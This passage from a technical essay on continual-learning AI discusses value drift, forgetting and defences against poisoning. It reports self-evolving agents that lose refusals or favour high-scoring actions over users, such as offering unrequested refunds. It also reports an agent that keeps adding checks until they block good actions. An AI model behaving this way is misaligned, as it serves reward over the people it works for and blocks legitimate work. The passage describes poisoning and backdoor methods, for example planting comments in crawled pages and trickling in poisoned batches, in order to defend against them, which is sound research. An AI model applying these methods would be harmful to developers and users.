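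So far nothing in the model limits the drift. Now suppose that after each example the value also moves back towards its original level by a fraction $p$ of the distance:

$$v_{t+1} = (1-p)\,v_t + h x_t, \qquad \text{average shift} \to \frac{hm}{p}$$

Here $v_t$ is the value after $t$ examples and $x_t$ is the signal. With $p = 0.001$, the slower learner's average shift settles at 0.2 and the faster one's at 2. If the faster learner also responds ten times as strongly to whatever pulls it back, so that $p = 0.01$, its average shift falls to 0.2 as well, but its random spread settles at about 0.7, which is still about three times the slower learner's 0.2.

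Regular character training could supply such a pull, and models may have some of it already. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far a model diverged from a reference model during a conversation and found that the divergence fluctuated around a stable level instead of growing steadily. This is encouraging, but a conversation is much shorter than months of learning.

Drift can also feed on itself, for instance when a system saves a record of its bad behaviour and later copies it. *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (2025) models the severity of a bias, $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Apart from random noise, its rate of change is

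$$\mu(x) = \alpha x(1-x) - \beta x^2 + \gamma$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of self-reinforcement, $\beta$ the strength of alignment training and $\gamma$ a constant source of new bias. The paper describes the bias as running away when $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. With $\gamma$ at zero, however, the formula has a resting point at $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, so the bias would level off at 0.75 if $\alpha$ were three times $\beta$. The damping term depends on $x^2$ and is therefore very weak at first, so even a small bias tends to grow.

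### Whether behaviour diverges after 1,000 interactions

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reports that agents' behaviour diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions in simulations. Chu warns that this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate of how long drift takes, because real inputs may vary much more or less than simulated ones.

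Even that may be too generous, because the figure has no traceable primary source. Chu credits the simulations to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), but that paper contains neither a simulation nor the figure.

Lam and colleagues give a short theorem about stored memories. A system may distort a memory a little each time it rewrites it. For example, "likes mildly spicy food" might become "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food". If each rewriting adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ rewritings is at most $T\epsilon$. If the system also checks its memory against an unalterable log of the original events every $N$ steps, the error stays below about $N\epsilon$, plus any error the check fails to fix. The theorem is about the accuracy of memories, not values, but an assistant with a false memory of what its user wants may behave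 as if its values had changed.

The closest available simulation is *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), which modelled 847 multi-agent workflows. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions, and by 600 interactions nearly half of the agents had drifted from their original task. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are weak evidence about real agents.

There is probably no single number of examples after which every system needs checking. In the drift model above, the slower learner reaches an average shift of 0.2 after 1,000 examples, and the faster one after 100. A figure measured on one system would therefore be a poor guide to when a more sample-efficient one needs checking.

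### Safety after an agent learns from experience

Experiments on self-evolving agents, which improve by learning from their own work, give more direct evidence. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion weights, before and after it accumulated a memory of its own experience. Although nobody had planted anything in that memory, the agent's rate of refusing harmful instructions fell by 45%, and the share of those instructions that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

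They also gave several models a memory of past successes and failures. The models sometimes acted unsafely with this memory but never without it, partly because they learned to favour whatever had scored well before, even when it didn't serve the user. For example, a shopping assistant whose memory shows that refunds earn high ratings might start offering them to people who never asked for one.

Shao and colleagues observed that a specific incident in an agent's experience could trigger this kind of change, whereas damage from retraining the weights built up gradually. That fits the strong effect a few examples can have in context. The unsafe behaviour did not appear without memory, which also suggests that the underlying model had not changed.

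Some values may be harder to shift than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested coding agents with instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy, and used comments in the code to pressure the agents. They readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted pressure against those values. Violations tended to increase as the pressure accumulated.

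In the drift model, the pull towards the original behaviour seems to be stronger for values an AI model already holds firmly. This offers some protection, but an attacker could exploit it by presenting a harmful change as a security measure. The experiment covered only three AI models and three pairs of safety-related values, and even security and privacy did not fully resist pressure.

### Skills lost along the way

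A system that keeps learning can also lose old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In a neural network, this happens when training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on. Agents that rewrite their own instructions or memory can forget too, even if their weights never change.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods on Gemini 3.6 Flash with its weights frozen. ReasoningBank saves lessons and retrieves the one that best matches each new task. GEPA rewrites the agent's shared instructions, and Meta-Harness can also edit the agent's memory, skill files and control code. The agents worked through tasks in blocks of 50, such as database queries followed by requests that required other software. After each block, the researchers tested them on separate tasks of every kind.

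GEPA raised accuracy the most on the tasks it was currently learning, by an average of 6.2 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy the most on other kinds of task, by 4.3 points. ReasoningBank gained 3.3 points and lost 1.9, while Meta-Harness gained 2.2 and lost 2.1. These losses include both forgetting of earlier tasks and interference with tasks the agent had not yet reached.

In one test, some customers left out necessary information, and the agent was supposed to ask for it. Before training on these requests, it asked at most 5.8% of the time. Training with Meta-Harness raised this to 60.8%. The next 50 customers made similar requests but left nothing out, so the agent didn't need to ask, and it accepted an edit that replaced its rule about asking with an instruction to act immediately. After that, it asked in only 8.5% of the cases where information was missing.

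Storing lessons separately helped only when the tasks were clearly different. ReasoningBank showed no forgetting after moving between science experiments, software requests and databases. But requests with missing information looked so much like complete ones that, by the end, it retrieved a lesson from the wrong group for 52% of the incomplete requests.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, found similar losses in agents that changed their workflows, skills, memory or weights. In the workflow test, they started with a procedure that worked on simple customer-service tasks and let the agent revise it for complex ones. The agent kept adding checks until some of them rejected good actions. It then solved 41.8% of the simple tasks and 23.9% of the complex ones, compared with 52.8% and 33.4% when the researchers made it preserve the main features of the original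 procedure. The differences were much smaller for skills and weights, mostly around one or two percentage points.

These experiments measured competence, not values, but the two are easy to confuse. An assistant that stops warning people about a dangerous battery may have forgotten how to recognise one, or it may still recognise the danger but put the sale first. Its developer could show it the specifications and ask whether the battery is safe. If it answers incorrectly, it has probably lost a skill. If it answers correctly but still recommends the battery to customers, a change in values is more likely.

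The pattern of errors also helps distinguish forgetting from a change in values. An assistant that has forgotten how to compare printing costs should make mistakes in favour of both cheap and expensive printers. If nearly all its mistakes favour the expensive ones, forgetting is a poor explanation. Losing the habit of asking for missing information falls somewhere between the two. The agent could still ask questions, but its instructions were now to act first, and in a more powerful system that could look like recklessness.

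### Whether efficient learners forget less

Yu and colleagues derived a formula that helps to answer this. Suppose an agent already does as well as it can on its old tasks, and an update of size $\eta$ moves it in the direction $g$ that the new task favours. The loss on the old tasks then rises by approximately

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. The update does little harm if it avoids the directions that the old tasks depend on.

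A step ten times as large causes a hundred times as much forgetting, but a more efficient learner may take only a tenth as many steps. When the formula is extended to many steps, the total depends on their directions. If all the steps point the same way, both learners travel the same distance and forget the same amount. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel out, and the learner with fewer, larger steps forgets about ten times as much. This resembles the drift model, in which larger steps leave the average shift unchanged but increase the randomness.

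An efficient learner could avoid this forgetting if its efficiency came from changing only what a new lesson required. People can learn a colleague's name without forgetting how to drive. Of the three methods that Chen and colleagues tested, those that learned more usually also forgot more, but all three used the same underlying model. The trade-off may therefore reflect where each method stored its lessons, and we can't infer from it how a better learner would behave.

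Forgetting also matters less if relearning takes few examples. GEPA forgot the most but finished with the largest overall improvement, 3.7 percentage points above where it started. A system that could recover a lost skill from three examples might forget often without much harm, as long as somebody noticed the loss before it mattered.

### Whether quick learning allows quick correction

Continual learning offers a way to retrain a system soon after it misbehaves in a situation its developer didn't foresee. According to the post on continual learning, this is a possible benefit and might work better than today's usual remedy of editing the system's instructions. The post also describes the risk that a method that teaches job skills well may not teach alignment equally well. Skills often come with a clear score, while a developer may struggle to show through a few corrections what kind of honesty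 it wants.

Correction can start only after someone has noticed the problem. In the drift model, 500 conversations shift the slower learner by an average of 0.1 and the faster one by 1. To catch the faster learner at an average shift of 0.1, its developer would have to check it after every 50 conversations. A correction also may not last. The agent that learned to ask for missing information lost the habit within one block of tasks, so a fast learner may need reminders for as long as its job pushes it away from the corrected behavior.

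Slower learning also has a drawback, because some changes in a person's values are legitimate. A customer who has lost a job may want cheaper products, and an assistant that keeps offering luxury goods no longer serves their interests. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) simulated an AI system that tracks a person's changing values by averaging over the past. The averaging smoothed out short-lived experiments, but it also anchored the system to the person's older values.

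A system that learns faster follows real changes in a person's preferences more closely, but it also reacts more to a bad mood or a dishonest message. If a preference moves by $u$ per conversation and the system closes a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap each time, its lag settles at $u/\lambda$. With $u = 0.01$, the lag is 1 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 0.1 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. One compromise would be to let a system learn a customer's budget quickly while changing its standards of honesty slowly, if at all.

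### Signs of drift and what else could cause them

Drift may first show up as small changes in ordinary work, though these don't prove that a system's values have changed. Rath suggests tracking whether the system still gives similar answers to equivalent requests, uses its tools in the same way and needs human correction no more often than before. A financial assistant might gradually write more about opportunities and less about risks without being told to.

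| Sign | Another possible cause | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores a customer's current wishes | It is acting on an outdated fact | See whether its choice fits the old fact |
| It departs from its assigned goal | The instructions are ambiguous | Repeat the task with clearer instructions |
| It keeps repeating an odd behaviour | It is copying earlier parts of the session | Start a new conversation |
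| It stops giving warnings | It has lost the skill of spotting danger | Ask directly whether the item is dangerous |
| People correct it more often | It is getting harder or different tasks | Give it a fixed set of old tasks |

An agent can act on outdated facts even when its input contains the current ones. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) studied such failures, which better retrieval would not fix. They are also hard to identify, since two AI judges from different model families agreed only modestly on which failures belonged in this category.

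Unclear instructions explain some apparent drift. Menon and colleagues found that agents often expressed support for their assigned goal but did not fully follow it, partly because the instructions were ambiguous. With stronger instructions, GPT-5-mini followed the goal consistently. However, an agent may also resolve an ambiguity according to an existing bias, which a clearer prompt can hide without removing.

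When a system strays from its goal only late in a session, a likely cause is that it is copying its earlier replies. In one experiment, *Technical Report* filled agents' histories with examples of the agents giving meaningless replies. The agents strayed further from their goal as the number of examples grew, which suggests they were matching a pattern and not just losing track of old instructions. Starting a new conversation won't help if the system has saved the pattern in its memory.

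A changed value is the more likely explanation when the same bias appears in new conversations, on unrelated subjects and under clear instructions, and when the system can still describe the better deal if asked.

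## Checking data before a model learns from it

Checking the data first can keep a system from learning a bad lesson, whereas watching for drift reveals the lesson only after the system has learned it. The table lists six checks in the order a developer would normally make them.

| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Record where each example came from | Material from unknown or discredited sources | A trusted source that an attacker has taken over |
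| Remove duplicates and linked sources | One author posting many copies | Fake accounts that look unrelated |
| Screen the content | Odd strings, open commands, harmful text | Plausible falsehoods and traits with no visible sign |
| Compare batches | Patterns that appear only across many examples | A few examples fed in slowly |
| Hold suspicious items back | Falsehoods that someone corrects in the meantime | Anything that nobody disputes |
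| Require approval before a lesson enters memory or weights | Lessons that outsiders have no business teaching | False entries that the approver believes |

Greater sample efficiency makes these checks harder, because fewer bad examples have to get through to affect the model. But it may also let a developer train on so little data that people can read all of it.

### Recording where each example came from

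A useful record for a web page gives its site, author and date, and how it reached the dataset. For machine-written text, the record also names the model that wrote it. If one document turns out to be poisoned, the developer can use these records to find everything else from the same source. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of pretraining data is part of an agent's security, since their backdoor survived all the clean training that followed.

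The record should cover passages as well as pages, because strangers can write on other people's websites. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages and simulated planting comments in them. About 72% of the comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of an open pretraining dataset.

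Multiplying the three figures gives a success rate of about 0.13% for an attacker who tries pages at random. The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which is feasible with software that posts automatically. If the attack needed only 25 documents, about 19,000 pages would be enough. A record that listed only the website would attribute all these comments to the website's owner.

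### Removing duplicates and linked sources

Deleting repeated documents stops an attacker from planting enough poisoned documents by posting one page 250 times. It had no effect on the planted comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation, probably because the filter compared whole documents and each comment appeared under a different article.

A stronger check groups documents by who is behind them. If shared accounts or payment details link 250 reviews to one printer maker, the developer can keep five and drop the rest. With a limit of five per source, an attacker who needs 250 documents also needs 50 sources that look unconnected. If 25 documents are enough to poison a more sample-efficient model, the attacker needs only five sources, and if one document is enough, the limit has no effect. The developer of such a model would therefore have to lower the limit or get better at spotting false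 identities.

### How much a filter has to catch

Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned documents as far as the content filter. To keep the number of survivors below a dose of $D$, the filter has to catch a share greater than

$$1 - \frac{D}{1000}$$

| Dose | Catch rate must exceed | Catch rate for a 95% chance of staying below the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 75% | about 77% |
| 25 | 97.5% | about 98.3% |
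| 1 | 99.9% | about 99.995% |

The last column gives the chance that at least one document gets through, assuming the filter has the same chance of catching each document independently. With a catch rate of 99.9%, one document gets through on average, and the chance of at least one getting through is 63%.

Poisoned documents in a real attack often resemble each other, so a filter that misses one may miss most of them. An average catch rate of 90% could mean that the filter catches 90% of the documents in every attack, or that it catches every document in nine attacks and none in the tenth. Developers should therefore check the filter's lowest catch rate on any single attack as well as its average.

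The calculation must also include false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean documents discards a million good ones from a collection of a billion. Even if it catches all 1,000 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) notes the same problem in systems that look up documents before answering. When attacks are rare, false alerts outnumber real ones unless the false-alarm rate is extremely low.

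In pretraining, a developer can usually discard these documents with little harm. By the Chinchilla formula, losing 5% of the data at random raises the part of the loss that comes from limited data by only about 1.4%. But false alarms aren't random. A filter that tends to flag unusual dialects or articles about computer security will remove a large share of the training data on those subjects. That leaves fewer legitimate documents to counteract a planted one, so an overly strict filter can make some subjects easier to poison.

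### How well content screening works

Ordinary quality filters barely distinguish poison from other text. In tests by Graf and colleagues, they removed 94.5% of the planted comments but also 92.8% of the natural ones. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. In the same study, rewriting removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

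Another common method is to discard text to which a language model assigns low probability. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this on poisoned training questions, allowing up to 5% false alarms. The filter caught 2.8% of one set and none of another, because the poisoned questions were more predictable than the clean ones. A related filter scored examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted their answers, and nearly every poisoned example scored lower than the clean ones. Reversing this filter would have worked very well here, but a developer would have to know in advance whether poisoned examples score higher or lower.

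More elaborate filters can fail too. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones. The poisoned examples made the trained model more likely to reveal questions other people had contributed.

The best existing filter tested missed most of the poisoned examples and had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 combines the share of poisoned examples a filter catches with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and a perfect filter scores 1. A filter that caught 40% of the poisoned examples would get this score if about 36% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

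A language model can also judge the examples, which works well when the poison is conspicuous. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), such a judge caught every example that contained a strange trigger word, while flagging 6% of the clean ones. The paper also tested answers written by a model with a hidden preference, such as for the United Kingdom, after every visible reference to it had been removed. Even when given a full description of the attack and its target, the judge caught at most 5.8% of these answers, roughly the rate at which judges flag clean data.

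Models trained on the filtered answers still picked up the preference. In one test, GPT-4.1 chose Catholicism as its favourite 66% of the time after the judge filtered the data, and 64% of the time after the researchers removed a random tenth of it. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the rate to 44%.

This attack also worked when the model that wrote the data and the model that learned from it came from different families. Developers therefore cannot depend on a different starting model for protection, even though it limits subliminal learning from number lists. However, the datasets in the main tests consisted entirely of poisoned answers, so the result is most worrying for a developer who takes a whole dataset from one supplier, and that developer can at least check who the supplier is.

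### Why examples need to be judged together

Reading examples one at a time fails when they are harmful only in combination. Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned examples that are harmless alone can create a backdoor when surrounded by clean examples. Reading also fails when nothing in the text shows what a model will learn from it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a model's preference for an animal can pass to another model through accurate paraphrases, even when the paraphrased text contradicts the preference. The paper suggests tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly.

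An attacker can also add poisoned examples gradually. Suppose each weekly batch naturally contains about 100 slightly suspicious-looking documents, give or take 10. Five poisoned documents a week would go unnoticed. Over 50 weeks, though, they would add 250 to an expected total of 5,000, which normally varies by about 70, so a developer who kept a running count would probably notice. If the attack needed only 25 poisoned documents, the attacker could add one every two weeks, and the excess would be far too small to detect even in the running count.

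Comparing examples with the surrounding data can improve detection a great deal. *TraceGuard* (2026) filters data that combines media, such as images with captions, using relationships across the whole collection. On 19 poisoned collections, it caught an average of 98.4% of the poison and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. Three rival filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poison on average. Out of 1,000 poisoned examples, TraceGuard would leave 16 at its average rate and 100 at its worst, 90%. Both remainders are too small for an attack that needs 250 examples, but the larger one is enough for an attack that needs only 25.

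### Looking at how the data would change the model

Some filters calculate how training on an example would change the model's weights, regardless of what the example looks like. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the change each example would make to the model's output layer. The researchers found that poisoned examples tend to push the weights in more directions at once than clean examples do, perhaps because they teach both the normal task and the planted response.

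The filter caught all the poison in every main test, which covered four attacks on four question-answering datasets. On one dataset, its F1 scores were around 70%, which means it also flagged roughly 9% of the clean examples. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, so 1,000 processors could check a billion short examples in under a day. But every attack taught the model to add the same malicious link, and a planted behaviour with more varied wording might be harder to detect.

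A similar method can find data that weakens a model's refusals without looking harmful. In 2024 Luxi He and colleagues used it to pick 100 such examples. After fine-tuning on them, the model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made the method fast enough to score 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight processors. They removed the 20% whose effect on the weights most resembled that of unsafe answers. An automated attack then succeeded against a small Qwen model 37% of the time, down from 47.7%. That is a modest improvement for discarding nearly 190,000 examples. Removing the 20% that a language-model judge rated worst instead left the rate at 47.3%.

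Reddy and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment. Given one insecure and one secure example, the method ranked the insecure one higher 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another, where guessing would give 50%. These tests used models that were already misaligned and samples of their harmful answers, so they are better evidence for tracing a known problem than for preventing an unknown one.

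What if nobody knows which trait to look for? Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, start from the idea that a model with a hidden trait should leave much the same trace in everything it writes, while the skills in its coding and dialogue data will differ. They fine-tune separate copies of one model on several datasets from the same source and compute

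$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average change in the weights and $S$ measures how much the changes vary between datasets. Suppose four datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 in the direction of coding skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 5 for coding, but the variance is 0.01 for the trait and 9 for coding. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and about 0.6 for coding. The developer can then exaggerate the change in the direction that stands out and see how the model behaves.

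The method recovered hidden animal preferences in a model with seven billion weights. It returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to interpret the result. Egan and colleagues say the method can also fail if the trait is uneven across the datasets or if the tasks themselves require the trait.

A developer can also fine-tune a trial copy and have a language model review the change before adopting it. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), the reviewer read a one-page summary of which words the change affected most and a description of the fine-tuning's purpose. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored versions of a small model and 7 of 320 clean ones. When the stated purpose permitted the planted change, the reviewer flagged only one of the 47, as intended.

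Running the trial copy was at least as effective as inspecting its weights. The same reviewer flagged 46 of the 47 when given a summary of how the copy's outputs had changed on six ordinary tasks. When fine-tuning had trained only a small set of added weights, the reviewer found 41 of 48 backdoors from the outputs and none from the weights. When inspecting the weights, it also missed all 12 backdoors that changed a single character in a web address. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the review.

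Sample efficiency could help trial runs catch problems sooner. If 25 examples are enough to teach a model a bad habit, a trial on a small batch may reveal it, whereas a slower learner might show nothing until much later. The trial should also include the ordinary data the batch will be mixed with.

### Holding items back

Waiting before training on new text gives other people time to find mistakes in it. For instance, a developer could use only Wikipedia text that has survived a month of editing, rather than all the text as it stands on one day. This would stop an attacker who changes pages just before a snapshot, as long as someone notices the change.

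Delays are a bigger drawback for a system whose main advantage is learning quickly. A shopping assistant should know about a battery recall the day it is announced. The assistant could read the notice immediately in its current input, and the developer could wait before adding the notice to lasting memory or training data.

### Approving memory entries

Long-term memory needs a stricter check because a single poisoned entry can be enough to do harm. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four detectors designed to find planted instructions. The best caught 67.7% of the attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught 84.4% of conspicuous attacks, such as open commands to save something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help.

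Limiting what an agent may save seems more promising. Two agents in the same study used the same underlying model, but one had much looser rules about saving. It stored planted but plausible facts 64.5% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the other. The agents differed in other ways too, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a gate that combines several checks, such as searches for suspicious phrases and a model's judgement, into one trust score. The system saves an entry to memory only if its score is high enough. A well-written lie can still get a high score if the score is based on content, so the gate should also take into account who supplied the information.

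Origins are easy to lose, however. A summary may drop the source of a claim, a trusted tool may repeat the claim, or the attacker may invent several sources that agree. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) found that attacks of this kind succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences. The paper's system attaches an origin to each entry when it is written, and raises the entry's trust level only after sources the attacker cannot fake confirm it. In tests on eight leading models, no attack succeeded and legitimate uses still worked. Under such a system, "this printer never jams" would remain labelled as a seller's claim however often the assistant rewrote it.

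These checks have to run on ordinary conversations too. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the side effects of four of them when there was no attack. A language model that screened each message before saving it blocked 0.4% of messages. Another check judged each memory when the system retrieved it and dropped 2.2% of memories, which affected 14.9% of questions. A reviewer looked at a sample of 50 drops and found only 2 justified.

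Accuracy did not measurably fall, though the experiment could have missed a drop of a few percentage points. Together, the checks increased token use by only 4.5%. However, average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm to an individual user, such as one whose nut allergy the system has dropped.

Asking users to approve every entry would probably teach them to click "yes" without reading. It makes more sense to ask only about entries with serious consequences, such as new payment details or standing instructions to share information. The developer should also approve a lesson before it enters weights that many users share, because one user's consent shouldn't decide how the system treats everyone else.

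### Small datasets that people can inspect

Sample efficiency gives the defender one large advantage, which is having less data to check. At one cent a check, screening a billion documents costs 10 million dollars. A learner that needs a thousandth of the data could use a million documents, which would cost 10,000 dollars to screen. With the original 10 million, the developer could spend 10 dollars on each document, enough for someone to read it carefully and look into its source.

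Needing less data protects against poisoning only if the developer chooses better sources and checks them more thoroughly. A smaller random sample would not help. If a billion documents include 1,000 poisoned ones, a random million will include one on average, and that one is enough if the number needed to compromise the model also falls by a factor of a thousand, from 250 to less than one. A developer who trained the more efficient learner on the whole billion would also gain no protection.

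A small collection also can't contain every obscure fact. The developer could let the system look such facts up, which keeps them out of the weights but exposes the system to whatever it reads. Careful reading would miss traits that leave no visible sign in the text, so the developer would still need to know which person or model wrote each document.

The approach fails when a system has to learn from open-ended experience. If a shopping assistant has a million conversations a day, each one is a new item to check, and the developer can't choose the customers. Automatic checks at one cent each would cost 10,000 dollars a day, but careful reading at 10 dollars each would cost 10 million. Carefully reading a random 1% would cost 100,000 dollars a day. That sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation if there were 250 that day, but only a 22% chance if there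 were 25.

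## Limiting, testing and reversing what a model has learned

Some bad examples will get past any check, so a developer also has to limit how much each one can change the system, detect changes that do happen, and be able to undo them. Unless the system can tell true examples from false ones, a limit on what it can learn from one example applies to both. For example, a limit that keeps one false document from convincing a shopping assistant that a printer is safe also keeps the assistant from learning from one accurate report that the printer catches fire. The limit therefore removes the ability to learn from few examples, which is what made the system attractive.

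### Differential privacy

Differential privacy turns such a cap into a mathematical guarantee. Researchers developed it to keep personal data from leaking, and it works by making the result of a computation depend very little on any one record. Let $M$ be a training method that involves some randomness, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results $B$,

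$$\Pr[M(D)\in B] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in B] + \delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stronger guarantee, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The result can be any property of the trained model, such as whether a coupon code makes it recommend HP.

An attacker usually plants more than one example. Applying the rule $k$ times gives the version for groups, which *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) uses to prove limits on poisoning:

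$$\Pr[M(D)\in B] \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_k)\in B] + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

Here $D_k$ differs from $D$ in $k$ examples. Suppose that training on clean data would produce the coupon backdoor one time in a million, and that $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. Ignoring $\delta$, one poisoned document can multiply that chance by at most 1.1, and 25 documents by at most 12. The upper bound on the backdoor's probability reaches 100% at about 138 documents, so the guarantee gives no protection against 250, for which the factor is 72 billion.

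That figure holds for any learner, however sample-efficient, which is very useful when attacks need fewer and fewer poisoned documents. But the same limit applies to learning true information. Raising the chance that the assistant knows about a battery recall from 1% to 90% means multiplying it by 90, which takes at least 45 documents at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For one document to be enough, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 4.5, and then two poisoned documents could multiply the chance of a backdoor by 8,100. A developer therefore can't have a model whose weights learn from single documents and also a meaningful guarantee against a handful of poisoned ones.

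### What the guarantee costs today

Training with differential privacy usually involves calculating each example's effect on the weights separately, shrinking ("clipping") any effect above a set size, adding random noise to the total, and then adjusting the weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes that calculating each effect separately takes much more memory and time than ordinary training.

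Google trained a language model with one billion weights this way from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), each update used about 518,000 sequences of text, and the noise was 0.61 times the largest effect one sequence could have. The noise can therefore hide a lesson that appears in only one sequence. If 1,000 sequences in one update taught the same thing, their combined effect could be about 1,600 times the noise.

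The model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on a trivia test, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The guarantee was also too weak to stop most poisoning. With $\varepsilon$ at 2, five sequences can multiply a probability by 22,000. The guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, and a document as long as the ones Souly and colleagues planted would take up at least two. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times.

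Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how often a fact must be repeated for a model to learn it. They invented countries and capitals and trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on them for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 30$, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass. At $\varepsilon = 13$ or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at 60 appearances per pass.

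An $\varepsilon$ of 30 gives no useful guarantee against even one poisoned example, yet the noise had already made facts 60 times harder to learn. False facts would presumably have been just as hard to plant, so protection in practice may be much stronger than the proof guarantees. But true facts would be just as hard to learn, and the models still make claims about what they failed to learn. On science topics, about 40% of the claims in VaultGemma's articles were correct, compared with about 50% for Gemma 3.

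These drawbacks should shrink as methods improve, and large datasets help because more examples teach the same thing. Proofs of robustness against backdoors are still far from covering chatbots. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers attackers who alter both the training data and the input, but its experiments use only two datasets of small images.

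Differential privacy is best suited to lessons that ought to come from many people, such as how politely customers like to be addressed. The assistant could instead store individual facts in a memory and look them up when needed. A developer could also train normally on documents that staff have vetted and limit the influence only of text that strangers wrote. This is one way to avoid the trade-off, but it works only as well as the vetting.

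### Cheaper limits

Clipping without noise has much smaller drawbacks, but it comes with no such guarantee. It mostly affects examples that would move the weights a long way, which include both planted lies and surprising news. It also protects better against attackers than against drift. In the drift model, shifting the faster learner by 2 takes 7 planted examples, and capping every signal at 1 would raise that to 20. If ordinary signals follow a bell curve, a job that slightly favours sellers would still shift the system about two-thirds as fast as without the cap.

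Developers can also penalise a model for moving away from a reference version:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the loss on the new task, and the second measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), stronger penalties generally reduced the drift that fine-tuning caused in two model families. The method in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) starts with a strong penalty and relaxes it over time. The paper describes the timing as a trade-off between learning the task and keeping out unwanted traits.

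At least one released model, Palmyra x6, was trained with this kind of penalty, combined with a single pass over the data and a low learning rate. Its developers expect the penalty to limit drift in refusals as well, but the *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) says they have not tested this rigorously.

A limit on how far each update can move a model from the previous version still lets changes add up, so 100 updates of one unit each can move it 100 units. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes a penalty for moving a model away from its earlier aligned versions. These should include the released version, which the developer tested most thoroughly. Even then, a penalty measured on ordinary inputs can miss a backdoor. If one input in a million contains the trigger, a complete change of behaviour on that input hardly affects the average.

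### Asking for a second source

A system can also require independent confirmation before it keeps what it has learned from a source. If it requires three unrelated sources, an attacker has to pose convincingly as all three, even when one document would have changed the model's behavior. A limit on documents per source doesn't give this protection, because it still lets that one document through.

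The delay is modest for widely reported facts. If two independent reports of a recall appear each day, the third arrives after a day and a half on average. The delay is a bigger problem for rare knowledge, because when only one engineer understands a fault, there may be no one else who can confirm it. Some facts, such as a customer's nut allergy, have only one proper source, and the assistant should simply believe the customer. A sensible rule would let people teach the system about themselves without confirmation, but require it for claims about products or for instructions that affect others.

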